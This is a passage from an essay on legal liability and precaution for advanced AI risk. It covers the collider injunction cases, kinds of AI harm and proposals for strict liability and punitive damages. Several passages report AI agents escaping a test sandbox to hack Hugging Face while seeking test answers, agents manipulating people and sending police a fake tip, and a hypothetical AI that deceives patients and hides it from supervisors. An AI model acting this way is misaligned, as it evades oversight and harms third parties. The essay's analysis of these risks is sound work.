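Delay also does harm, some of it irreversible, as when patients die while a cure waits for approval. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if it cuts the gain from 10 to less than about 4.4. Waiting may also fail to avoid the danger if a rival launches the same project. The probabilities in the example are invented, and the real ones for a new technology may be unknown. Option value therefore does not always favour caution, but it shows that a positive average outcome is not enough to justify an irreversible gamble.

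A judgment-proof firm would decide differently. If it keeps all the gains but bears only 1 per cent of the loss, the −50 becomes −0.5. Launching at once is then worth 8.95 to the firm and waiting 8.1, so it launches, though society would do better if it waited. Damages after the event cannot change this, because the firm has already counted the most it could pay.

### Asking a court to act first

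A court can sometimes issue an injunction ordering a firm not to begin a risky activity. American judges traditionally grant injunctions only if money would be an inadequate remedy, so harm that cannot be compensated ought to qualify easily. The European Court of Human Rights has a similar rule for emergency orders. According to PILA's *ECtHR unanimously rules not to impose any interim measures* (2025), a report on a dispute over the Romanian presidential election, the court requires an imminent risk of irreparable harm that compensation could not adequately repair.

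The harm is only a possibility, and Johnson found that American courts seldom issue an injunction merely because conduct is unreasonably dangerous. A negligence claim requires an injury, so bad driving that hurts nobody does not support one. People also rarely know in advance who will injure them, and when they do, the police or a regulator can usually deal with it. In 1892 a New York court refused to stop a neighbour's blasting, although it had already damaged the plaintiff's property. The court feared that a ban on blasting would "put an end to all public improvements". Judge Earl had expressed a similar worry about boilers and railways.

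Johnson's best precedent for such an injunction is a 1946 case from eastern Kentucky. A railway sued to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up its mine, because the ground above might slide onto the track. The trial judge refused, reasoning that money could pay for repairs to the track and that a landslide would hit a train only by an unlikely coincidence. The appeals court reversed the decision. It accepted that a disaster was unlikely but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

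The collider cases raised the same issue, but the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. In 2008 CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring in which protons would collide at record energies. Some theories allowed for the collisions to create microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected any such hole to evaporate at once. They added that cosmic rays had always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere, and that certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. A few critics, including the German biochemist Otto Rössler, feared that a black hole might survive and consume the Earth. They and others went to court in several countries.

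| Court | Date | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich district court | 2008 | Dismissed | CERN's immunity by treaty |
| European Court of Human Rights | August 2008 | Refused to halt the launch | No reasons given |
| Federal district court, Hawaii | September 2008 | Dismissed | Too little American involvement |
| German administrative courts | September to December 2008 | Refused an order | Harm not likely enough |
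| German Federal Constitutional Court | February 2010 | Declined to hear the complaint | No coherent account of the danger |
| US appeals court, Ninth Circuit | August 2010 | Upheld the dismissal | Speculative fear |

The European court refused only the emergency request. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the judges still had to consider whether the collider violated the right to life.

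The American plaintiffs, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, had no direct way to challenge the danger, so they argued that federal agencies should have published an environmental impact statement before helping to build the Large Hadron Collider. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that she had no jurisdiction, because the United States had paid only $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost and had no vote at CERN. She also rejected the plaintiffs' appeal to Europe's precautionary principle because it was not part of American law. She wrote that the debate concerned more than physicists, but that it belonged in politics.

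To have standing to sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an actual or credibly threatened injury. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing because he had shown only a speculative fear. The judges added that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling could not affect the collider. Standing is an obstacle for anyone who wants a court to prevent an improbable disaster. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, Mank (2010) expected a restrictive 2009 Supreme Court decision on standing to have its greatest effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more generous to plaintiffs. Mank preferred to let plaintiffs sue over any "realistic threat" of harm.

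Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to considering the merits. In BVerfG (2010), a German woman living in Zurich wanted her government to press CERN to run the collider at lower energies. The judges accepted that the state has a duty to protect life, and that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers this duty. Harm on an apocalyptic scale must be ruled out for practical purposes by the current state of science and technology. If experts seriously discuss a comprehensible route to such a disaster, or cannot fully exclude one, the state must take precautions or, if it is itself a participant, refrain from the activity.

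The judges then set two limits. First, all citizens of a technological society must bear the residual risk of purely hypothetical dangers, which resembles Judge Earl's view that everyone accepts some risk in return for the general good. Second, the government, rather than a court, weighs competing scientific opinions, provided it does so responsibly. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reported that the complainant lost because she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. The judges thought that without this requirement officials could not tell relevant warnings from prophecies. A later appeal in Münster also failed, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*.

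### Judging the scientists

Johnson thought that American courts should take on such cases and tried to work out how. A court can grant a temporary injunction when the plaintiff raises "serious questions" and the hardship of refusing it would sharply outweigh that of granting it. The end of the world outweighs any delay to an experiment, so the ruling depends on whether the questions are serious, and a judge cannot check the physics. Expert witnesses don't solve the problem, because Johnson says every expert fears either for his livelihood or for his life. Nobody can safely test the theory that the machine will destroy the Earth, and wide agreement among particle physicists proves little when their own conduct is at issue.

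Cost-benefit analysis is also unreliable here, because changing the guesses can reverse the result. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, had tried it on an earlier collider at Brookhaven. He estimated benefits of $2.1 billion over ten years, costs of $1.7 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of ending human life. He valued each life at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting. On these figures, the collider's expected costs exceeded its benefits by $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the value of a life to $35,000, and the benefits then exceeded the costs by $1.1 billion.

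Posner valued each life at $50,000 because he thought people want very little money for accepting tiny risks. Johnson objected that an improbable death is just as bad as any other. Extinction would cost $30 quadrillion at $5 million a life, the value economists inferred from wages in dangerous jobs, and the expected loss from Posner's collider would be $30 billion. Johnson reached $3.87 septillion by counting everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth. He also noted that a quick extinction might cost nothing under the tort rule that awards no damages for death itself. Growth models that trade extinction risk against income also depend on choices about how to value lives and whose lives to count.

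Johnson concluded that judges should examine the people and methods behind a safety assurance, since they cannot judge the science. They should ask whether the underlying theory is too new to trust, whether the work may contain mistakes, whether groupthink has discouraged doubt, and whether the people giving the assurance have an interest in the answer. CERN did poorly on several of these counts. Physicists had said in 1999 that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole, but by 2001 others had shown that CERN's collider might. Only people with ties to CERN wrote the two main papers on black-hole safety. Johnson also reports that physicists assessing the Brookhaven machine had called a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth "comfortable", though with six billion people alive that risk amounts to an expected 1.2 million deaths.

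Johnson concluded only that a court should hear the case, not that it should stop the collider. The collider has since run for well over a decade and found the Higgs boson, the particle physicists built it to look for. The courts' refusals to intervene therefore did no harm, although this does not prove that the early safety assurances were well founded. A weakness of Johnson's method is that almost every challenger could raise a serious question about bias, because insiders write most of the safety studies for any new technology. He recognised the danger that frivolous objectors could halt any project too complicated for a layman to follow.

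The German standard screens out such objectors by requiring a coherent account of the danger, and then imposes a demanding duty on the state. Advanced AI would be a harder case for it than the collider was. Most physicists who had studied the collider ruled out a disaster, while the median AI expert in the 2023 study by Karger and colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. Even so, a German complainant would have to explain how the disaster could happen and overcome the court's deference to the government. She could also enforce the duty only against the German state, and the leading AI companies are mostly American. In a US federal court, she would first have to persuade the judges that a 3 per cent chance is a credible threat of injury rather than a speculative fear.

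## Which harms from advanced AI fit the old conditions

If AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to hear a claim, but most of the harm AI does now looks more like a car crash or a defective drug. The third step of the argument, that transformative AI threatens harms outside the old conditions, may therefore hold for only some harms. The table sorts five kinds of harm by whether they fit the old conditions.

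| Harm | Diffuse? | Bounded? | Compensable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries to individual users | Mostly | Yes | As far as other injuries are | Deaths are not |
| Failure of, or attack through, one widely used model | No | Often in time, not in place | Up to what the firm or the state can pay | Usually, after repairs |
| Mass-casualty misuse | No | Not if the weapon spreads by itself | Barely | No |
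| Loss of human control | No | No | Not if the courts go too | Perhaps never |
| Lawful loss of work | Not if a whole trade goes at once | Partly | Money would help, but nobody owes it | Sometimes |

### Injuries to individual users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each in their own state's courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They say it reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes the suits as consumer protection cases. OpenAI says it has built parental controls,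 break reminders and other age-appropriate protections.

If the allegations about chatbots and suicide are true, the harm fits the old conditions fairly well. It falls on one user at a time, and each case has a victim or a family, a solvent defendant and a working court. Money cannot make up for a suicide, but the same is true of a death on the road. The harm fits least well on diffuseness, because a careless driver endangers only the people nearby, while a flaw in a chatbot reaches everyone who uses that version. The makers of the whooping cough vaccine faced a similar problem, with injuries scattered across the country and many lawsuits at once.

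Families who sue over a suicide will find it hard to prove that a chatbot's advice caused the death, since the person may already have been ill. States that sue for deception have an easier task, because they usually need not show that the deception caused a particular death. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. Dozens of private suits against OpenAI are also under way.

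In some of the suits, the states ask judges to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless its developer can demonstrate that it is aligned with human values. This would be prior authorisation by court order, and it would address loss of control, a danger that has not yet injured any of the states' residents.

### One fault in many places

A widely used AI model could carry a single fault into hospitals, banks and power companies at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt most predictions of AI catastrophe but take this danger seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it to the worms that spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines ran the same software that one weakness exposed them all. They also grant that a misbehaving AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks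 on its own) could destroy data on a vast scale if it controlled almost every consumer device.

An ordinary software failure shows roughly what such harms look like. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day and grounded flights around the world. Engineers had nearly all the computers working again within two weeks. The harm was simultaneous, which insurers fear most, but it was mostly financial and repairable. A government could compensate such losses even if the company responsible could not.

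A deliberate attack might do more damage. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) lists utilities, financial firms, hospitals and communications systems as targets that more capable AI could put at greater risk. An attack that cut off electricity for a week in winter would kill people, and this class of harm would then begin to resemble the next.

### Weapons in few hands

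Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that a better understanding of the world gives small groups more power to improve it and more power to damage it. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people but did not threaten humanity, and Nielsen asks how many people someone like him could kill with better tools. Nielsen's worst case is a "recipe for ruin", a simple and cheap set of instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but Nielsen expects that somebody will eventually find one, and that superintelligent AI would make this happen sooner.

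An attack with an engineered disease could kill a great many people in one event, and unlike an explosion, the disease could spread as far as its carriers travel. The attacker would probably be dead or too poor to pay damages. His victims might sue the company whose model had helped him, but they would have to show that the attack would have failed without that help, which would be hard because he had probably also used textbooks and laboratory suppliers. At the $13 million per life that American regulators use, a million deaths would be a loss of $13 trillion, more than any AI developer could pay.

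### Losing control

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their operators did not intend and nobody manages to stop them. Mild cases end when an engineer notices and shuts the system down, and the damage may be small enough for an ordinary lawsuit. In the severe case, the systems gain enough power to resist, and people might never regain control. Compensation would then depend on courts that people no longer ran.

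Nielsen thinks the debate pays too much attention to rebellious machines. A powerful system that obeys a dictator or a doomsday cult could do as much damage, so he would first ask how much power a system confers, and then who directs it. He is right about redress, because a coup can leave victims unable to go to court just as a machine takeover can.

### Losing a job to a better product

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, fears driverless trucks. If they take his job, he will have nobody to sue. English judges settled this principle in 1410, when the masters of a grammar school in Gloucester sued a rival who had opened a school nearby and forced them to cut their fees by more than half. The masters recovered nothing for their losses, because merely attracting a competitor's customers is not a legal wrong. Courts still apply this rule to rivals who offer a better or cheaper product, though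 they make exceptions for fraud or sabotage.

The rule has an economic reason. When a fire destroys a house, nobody gains what the owner loses. Suppose instead that a translator charges $100 for a job that an AI system does for $10. The customer saves $90. If the translator can earn $70 in the same hours at other work, she loses $30, and together they are $60 better off. But if she finds no other work, and her free time is worth nothing to her, she loses the full $100, and together they are $10 worse off.

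So the rule is easiest to defend when people who lose their work can find more of it. Historically there usually was more, though often not for the same people. Britain's handloom weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage in 1808 and did not get one. Over the next decades power looms drove most of them out of the trade, though their grandchildren lived in a richer country. Governments later paid some of the cost of such transitions through compulsory unemployment insurance, which began in Britain in 1911 and in the United States in 1935. Economic growth and the welfare state thus compensated for job losses as tort law did for accidents, under statutes that voters could change.

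Job displacement is weak evidence that AI breaks the old arrangements for redress, because courts never compensated displaced workers. AI could still strain the publicly funded help that came later. Workers could move to other trades if AI replaced one trade in a decade, but if it replaced many within a few years, they would have fewer places to go, and governments that depend on taxing wages would lose revenue just as more people needed help. The economy as a whole would be richer, so compensation would still be possible in principle, but legislators would have to fund it from something other than taxes on wages.

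Narayanan and Kapoor expect a more gradual change. They think more and more work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems, though they acknowledge that copywriters and translators have already lost many jobs. They want governments to strengthen the safety net, compensate people who lose from automation and consider taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. The philosopher Gus Skorburg is gloomier, and in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026) worries more about what happens as employers rebuild human work around AI than about a machine rebellion.

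### The case that AI stays within the conditions

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal technology" to mean one that people can govern as they have governed earlier inventions, without new powers to restrict who may build it. They count electricity as normal, so the term doesn't imply that a technology is trivial, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that it doesn't imply predictability either.

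They argue first that new technology spreads slowly. Laboratories can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it and customers have to change how they work. The gains from electricity took nearly forty years to appear in the productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings first. Uses where mistakes are dangerous spread even more slowly. One American company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

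Driverless taxis are the best recent example on their side. According to Skorburg, Waymo spent more than a decade on development before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it began with safety drivers on the new, sunny streets of suburban Phoenix. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had on the same roads. If other kinds of AI spread like this, their accidents will happen one at a time, and engineers will learn something from each before the next.

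Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI in many ways besides shaping a model's goals. A company can audit a system before use, monitor it at work, give it access only to what its task requires, and install a switch that halts it automatically, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. They argue that a system must prove reliable before people give it more responsibility. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine ordered to make paperclips consumes the world for materials. They answer that a robot that broke traffic laws while fetching paperclips from a shop would never be given a bigger job.

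Their last line of defence is resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it. Email filters stop a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, and controls on dangerous materials hinder a terrorist whether or not the terrorist uses a chatbot. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position in a year of rapid progress, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find promising drugs faster, while trials on patients still take years. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central.

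Critics have found gaps in this. *AI is not normal technology* points out that AI's effects could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of today's agents protects against a takeover for now, but he expects developers to make them more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves leave military AI out of their analysis and concede that a very large company might bring down civilisation before the market could punish its carelessness. They would prevent that by keeping any company from becoming so dominant.

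### How likely extreme harm is

Some of the people who build AI put the odds of catastrophe far higher. On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had also worked at its rival OpenAI, and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports both statements but does not share the alarm. He is more afraid that people will use AI to oppress and kill others, and courts would struggle to redress those harms too.

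Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined in a few days later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he listed loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks, and called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether anyone makes them hold a model back, rather than on a roll of "grim cosmic dice".

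Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all such estimates. An insurer can count past car crashes, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes or a precise model of them, and forecasters' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. They also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research may show the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the matter. A 10 per cent risk of nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions that nobody has yet made.

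But that comparison also supports the other side, because delay has option value if research can reveal whether the danger exists. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that restrictions also carry risks. Confining powerful AI to a few companies would leave everyone relying on the same few models and could deprive defenders of the tools they need against attackers.

Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody has described the catastrophe in convincing detail. A plan that a human can write down does not need superhuman intelligence, a persuasive enough warning would lead people to avert the disaster, and those who can imagine a workable route to extinction are wisely reluctant to publish it. These reasons explain why the evidence is thin, but it would be equally thin if the danger did not exist.

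Skilled forecasters in the study by Karger and colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at only 0.38 per cent, but even that implies a risk of about fifty in a million per year, against the American limit of one in a million for a rocket launch. The forecast covers a whole industry and the limit covers a single flight, but if the forecast is right, the risk is still well above what the state tolerates from rockets. To bring AI within the old limits, a sceptic has to argue that such estimates are meaningless, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, rather than just too high.

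### Whether smaller accidents come first

Thierer's argument from learning depends on small, visible accidents, and some happened in the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model when its agents broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely available AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the attack to two of its most capable models. The models were looking for the answers to the test. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

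The breach fit the old conditions because it had one main victim, limited damage and a defendant rich enough to pay. It was less clear whether criminal law applied. The security expert Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if done knowingly, and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

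Kapoor and Narayanan also read the episode as support for their view that small harms will give warning of danger. The agents drew wide publicity and a fierce public reaction while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. Known security methods would have prevented the breach. But both admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. The last admission is the most damaging to their original argument, because slow adoption by customers gives no protection against a system that escapes while its maker is still testing it.

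OpenAI also did not react to its early warnings. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that the agents had hijacked user accounts on Hugging Face and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May, nearly two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own technical report showed the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe a similar incident in which agents from Anthropic manipulated people. They also stress that the OpenAI breach turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

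OpenAI said in August that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability, its most dangerous rating, in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that the company had dismantled the team that makes such assessments. If that is accurate, the warning did not lead OpenAI to strengthen that team. The effect on politics was larger, although Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the hack was new and asks why this one changed the debate. Burst dams also influenced American judges unevenly.

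The two camps disagree most about the next few years. Many safety researchers expect agents to learn to conceal their reasoning. If they do, the small visible accidents would stop while the danger grew. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception. The 2026 agents were clumsy, so catching them shows little about how easy it would be to catch more skilful ones.

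### Whether society could recover

The case for resilience is partly compatible with concern about recipes for ruin. Nielsen points out that a disease which devastates one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, so preparation can limit a possible catastrophe to a bounded harm. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise complain that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome AI as a reason to spend more. The disagreement is over what Nielsen calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against however well a society had prepared. He thinks some are plausible, such as easily made machines that copy themselves without limit. If any exist, preparation cannot replace keeping people from discovering them.

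The answer also determines who could pay, because a public backstop works only if the state itself recovers from the harm. A cyberattack or a limited epidemic would probably meet that condition, but a dominant recipe might not.

### Whether talk of extinction serves the industry

Some critics distrust the warnings because of who gives them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Claims that a product could end the world also advertise its power, and rules that slow everyone may suit the leader. Butterick (2026), a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, makes a different complaint in *Big AI to humanity*. He calls scenarios of a machine-made super-virus "a vessel for fear" that does not help produce realistic policy.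 But he expects a catastrophe from alignment failures, which he thinks is much more likely than one from a malicious machine.

Self-interest does not explain all the warnings. Coxon gave up his job, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not sell AI models and want companies to stop building superhuman ones. Hutchins thought OpenAI's announcement of the hack was more publicity than confession, but a company looking for publicity had little reason to understate what its agents had done. Executives who warn of catastrophe also give future plaintiffs evidence that they foresaw the danger. Karpf's main objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because someone who believed the warning would still have reason not to let the leading company decide how fast to go.

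## How far tort law can be stretched

The Trump administration wants to restrain AI companies through lawsuits rather than new safety rules. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators liable for what they build. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents with their models immediately and to remedy any harm. It was reacting to news that Anthropic's models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. But American law does not yet settle who must pay when an AI agent does damage.

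### Developer or user

Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to find cheaper supplies, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to read its price list. The retailer didn't ask for a break-in, and the developer never saw the retailer's instructions. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents for deciding which of them pays or how careful a developer has to be, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does. Criminal law may not help, since the main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable for them.

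Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation) that negligence is the one kind of liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property. If a developer's carelessness lets its AI sales agent defraud a customer, the customer probably has no negligence claim, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan wants judges to close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them.

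Victims may also be able to sue under special rules for defective products, but courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, in a suit over a teenager's suicide. The companies settled that suit and four others in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Settlements are a common reason for the lack of precedents. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, and that the rest can take years or decades. Families began to sue the makers of general-purpose chatbots in significant numbers only in 2025.

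Product liability rules would not cover OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models and had not sold them, but negligence law might. Two years before the breach, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a model writing a computer worm that escapes during a test, and they thought the developer could be liable for careless containment.

A German court went further in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI summaries shown with its search results. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reports that the judges rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as Google's own business activity. That reasoning applies well to a company that publishes its own AI's words under its own name, but less well to the retailer's agent, which acts on a customer's orders.

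Several companies may contribute to the same agent, because one trains the model, another adapts it and a third puts it to work. In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024), Weil said that a victim could potentially sue all of them. According to him, in most states the victim can collect the full damages from any one defendant, which then has to recover the others' shares from them. In other states, each defendant owes only its own share. Suppose a retailer's agent causes a supplier to lose $10 million, a jury puts 70 per cent of the blame on the retailer and 30 per cent on the developer, and the retailer is bankrupt. The developer would pay $10 million if it owed the full damages and $3 million if it owed only its share.

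Legislators have begun to fill the gaps. California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed liability for developers that do too little to limit their models' hacking abilities, and Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan group of senators who want both users and makers to face civil and criminal liability.

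Dean Ball would rather developers and their customers divide the risk by contract. They usually know more about the job than a judge does, and they can assign the risk to whoever can prevent the harm more cheaply. Suppose a developer would have to spend $100,000 to stop its system from making an error in a hospital's records, while the hospital could catch the error for $20,000 by having a nurse check. If the developer takes $50,000 off the price and the hospital accepts the risk, the developer is $50,000 better off and the hospital is $30,000 better off.

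The supplier in the first example had no contract with anyone about the agent. The retailer and the developer can agree between themselves who ultimately pays for a break-in, but they cannot waive the supplier's right to sue. Most consumers accept terms they have not read, so the argument from bargaining is weak for them too.

### Strict liability for building the system

Weil proposes two changes to tort law so that AI companies pay for the risks they impose on outsiders. The first would make them strictly liable for harm from training and deploying advanced systems whose behaviour they cannot predict or control. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to the existing rule for people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger. Courts apply that rule to uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. They could extend it to AI without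 overturning any precedent, though Weil doubts they will do so unprompted.

Weil argues that negligence requires the victim to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, so the victim may have none to name. He adds that courts will not count refraining from building the system as a reasonable precaution.

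Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid of the House of Lords said that a club that cannot play cricket on a ground without substantial risk to others should not play there at all. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could say the same about releasing a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer pleaded that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's behaviour. Each claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, presumably because a jury would react badly to the other argument.

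He would instead let the jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a model encouraging a user to kill himself, so the victim would not need an expert to find the mistake. This is a smaller step than strict liability, and it addresses much of Weil's concern about proof. It helps victims less when the developer convinces the jury that it did everything a careful company could.

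The two also disagree about benefits. Suppose a developer publishes a model that finds flaws in software, and attackers use it to do $1 billion of damage while defenders use it to prevent $3 billion. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks but collects little from the defenders, so it may not publish the model, even though publication would leave society $2 billion better off. Under negligence, it can argue that publication was reasonable. Weil answers that governments should reward such benefits with grants, prizes or tax credits, as Congress already does on a large scale, instead of letting developers leave others to bear the damage. This works only if officials can identify benefits about as well as courts can identify harms.

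Strict liability also gives a judgment-proof company less reason to take care than negligence does. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that good testing might save the firm in court. They lose that argument under strict liability, and decisions pass to people who may care less about the risk.

### Charging for a near miss

Weil's other change deals with catastrophes that no company could pay for. Because courts could not collect after such a catastrophe, he would have them award punitive damages beforehand, whenever a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

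His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation comes to $10 million. But the people who deployed the system could not have been sure that the harm would be so limited. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected loss was $2 billion, and each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages.

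In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one victim's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the company trained or deployed the system. CP is the victim's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm the company should have expected. The last fraction is a weight, explained below, which equals 1 when there is only one kind of accident.

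Suppose a new model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion loss. The expected loss, N, is then $1 billion. The same flaw has a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $50 million accident, so the expected compensation, CT, is $500,000. If the accident happens, the compensation actually owed, CP, is $50 million. That is a hundred times CT, so the punitive damages are a hundred times N, or $100 billion. Before the launch, a 1-in-100 chance of paying that sum costs the developer $1 billion on average, which equals the risk it imposed on everyone else. The award is 2,000 times the compensation, which looks absurd if it is treated as a penalty for the $50 million accident alone.

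The weight depends on an elasticity, which measures how far precautions that would have reduced the expected harm from an accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If measures that halve the expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the risk of catastrophe by only a tenth, it is 0.2. EP is the elasticity for the victim's accident, and EA is the average elasticity for all the accidents the system might cause.

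Suppose the model could also cause a second $50 million accident, an arithmetic error in drug doses, again with a 1-in-100 chance. The elasticity is 1 for deception and 0.2 for the dosing error, so the average is 0.6. Total expected compensation is now $1 million. The formula gives punitive damages of about $83 billion for the deception and $17 billion for the dosing error. The developer's expected punitive damages are still $1 billion, but most of that comes from the accident that resembles the catastrophe, so the developer gains more by preventing deception than by preventing arithmetic errors.

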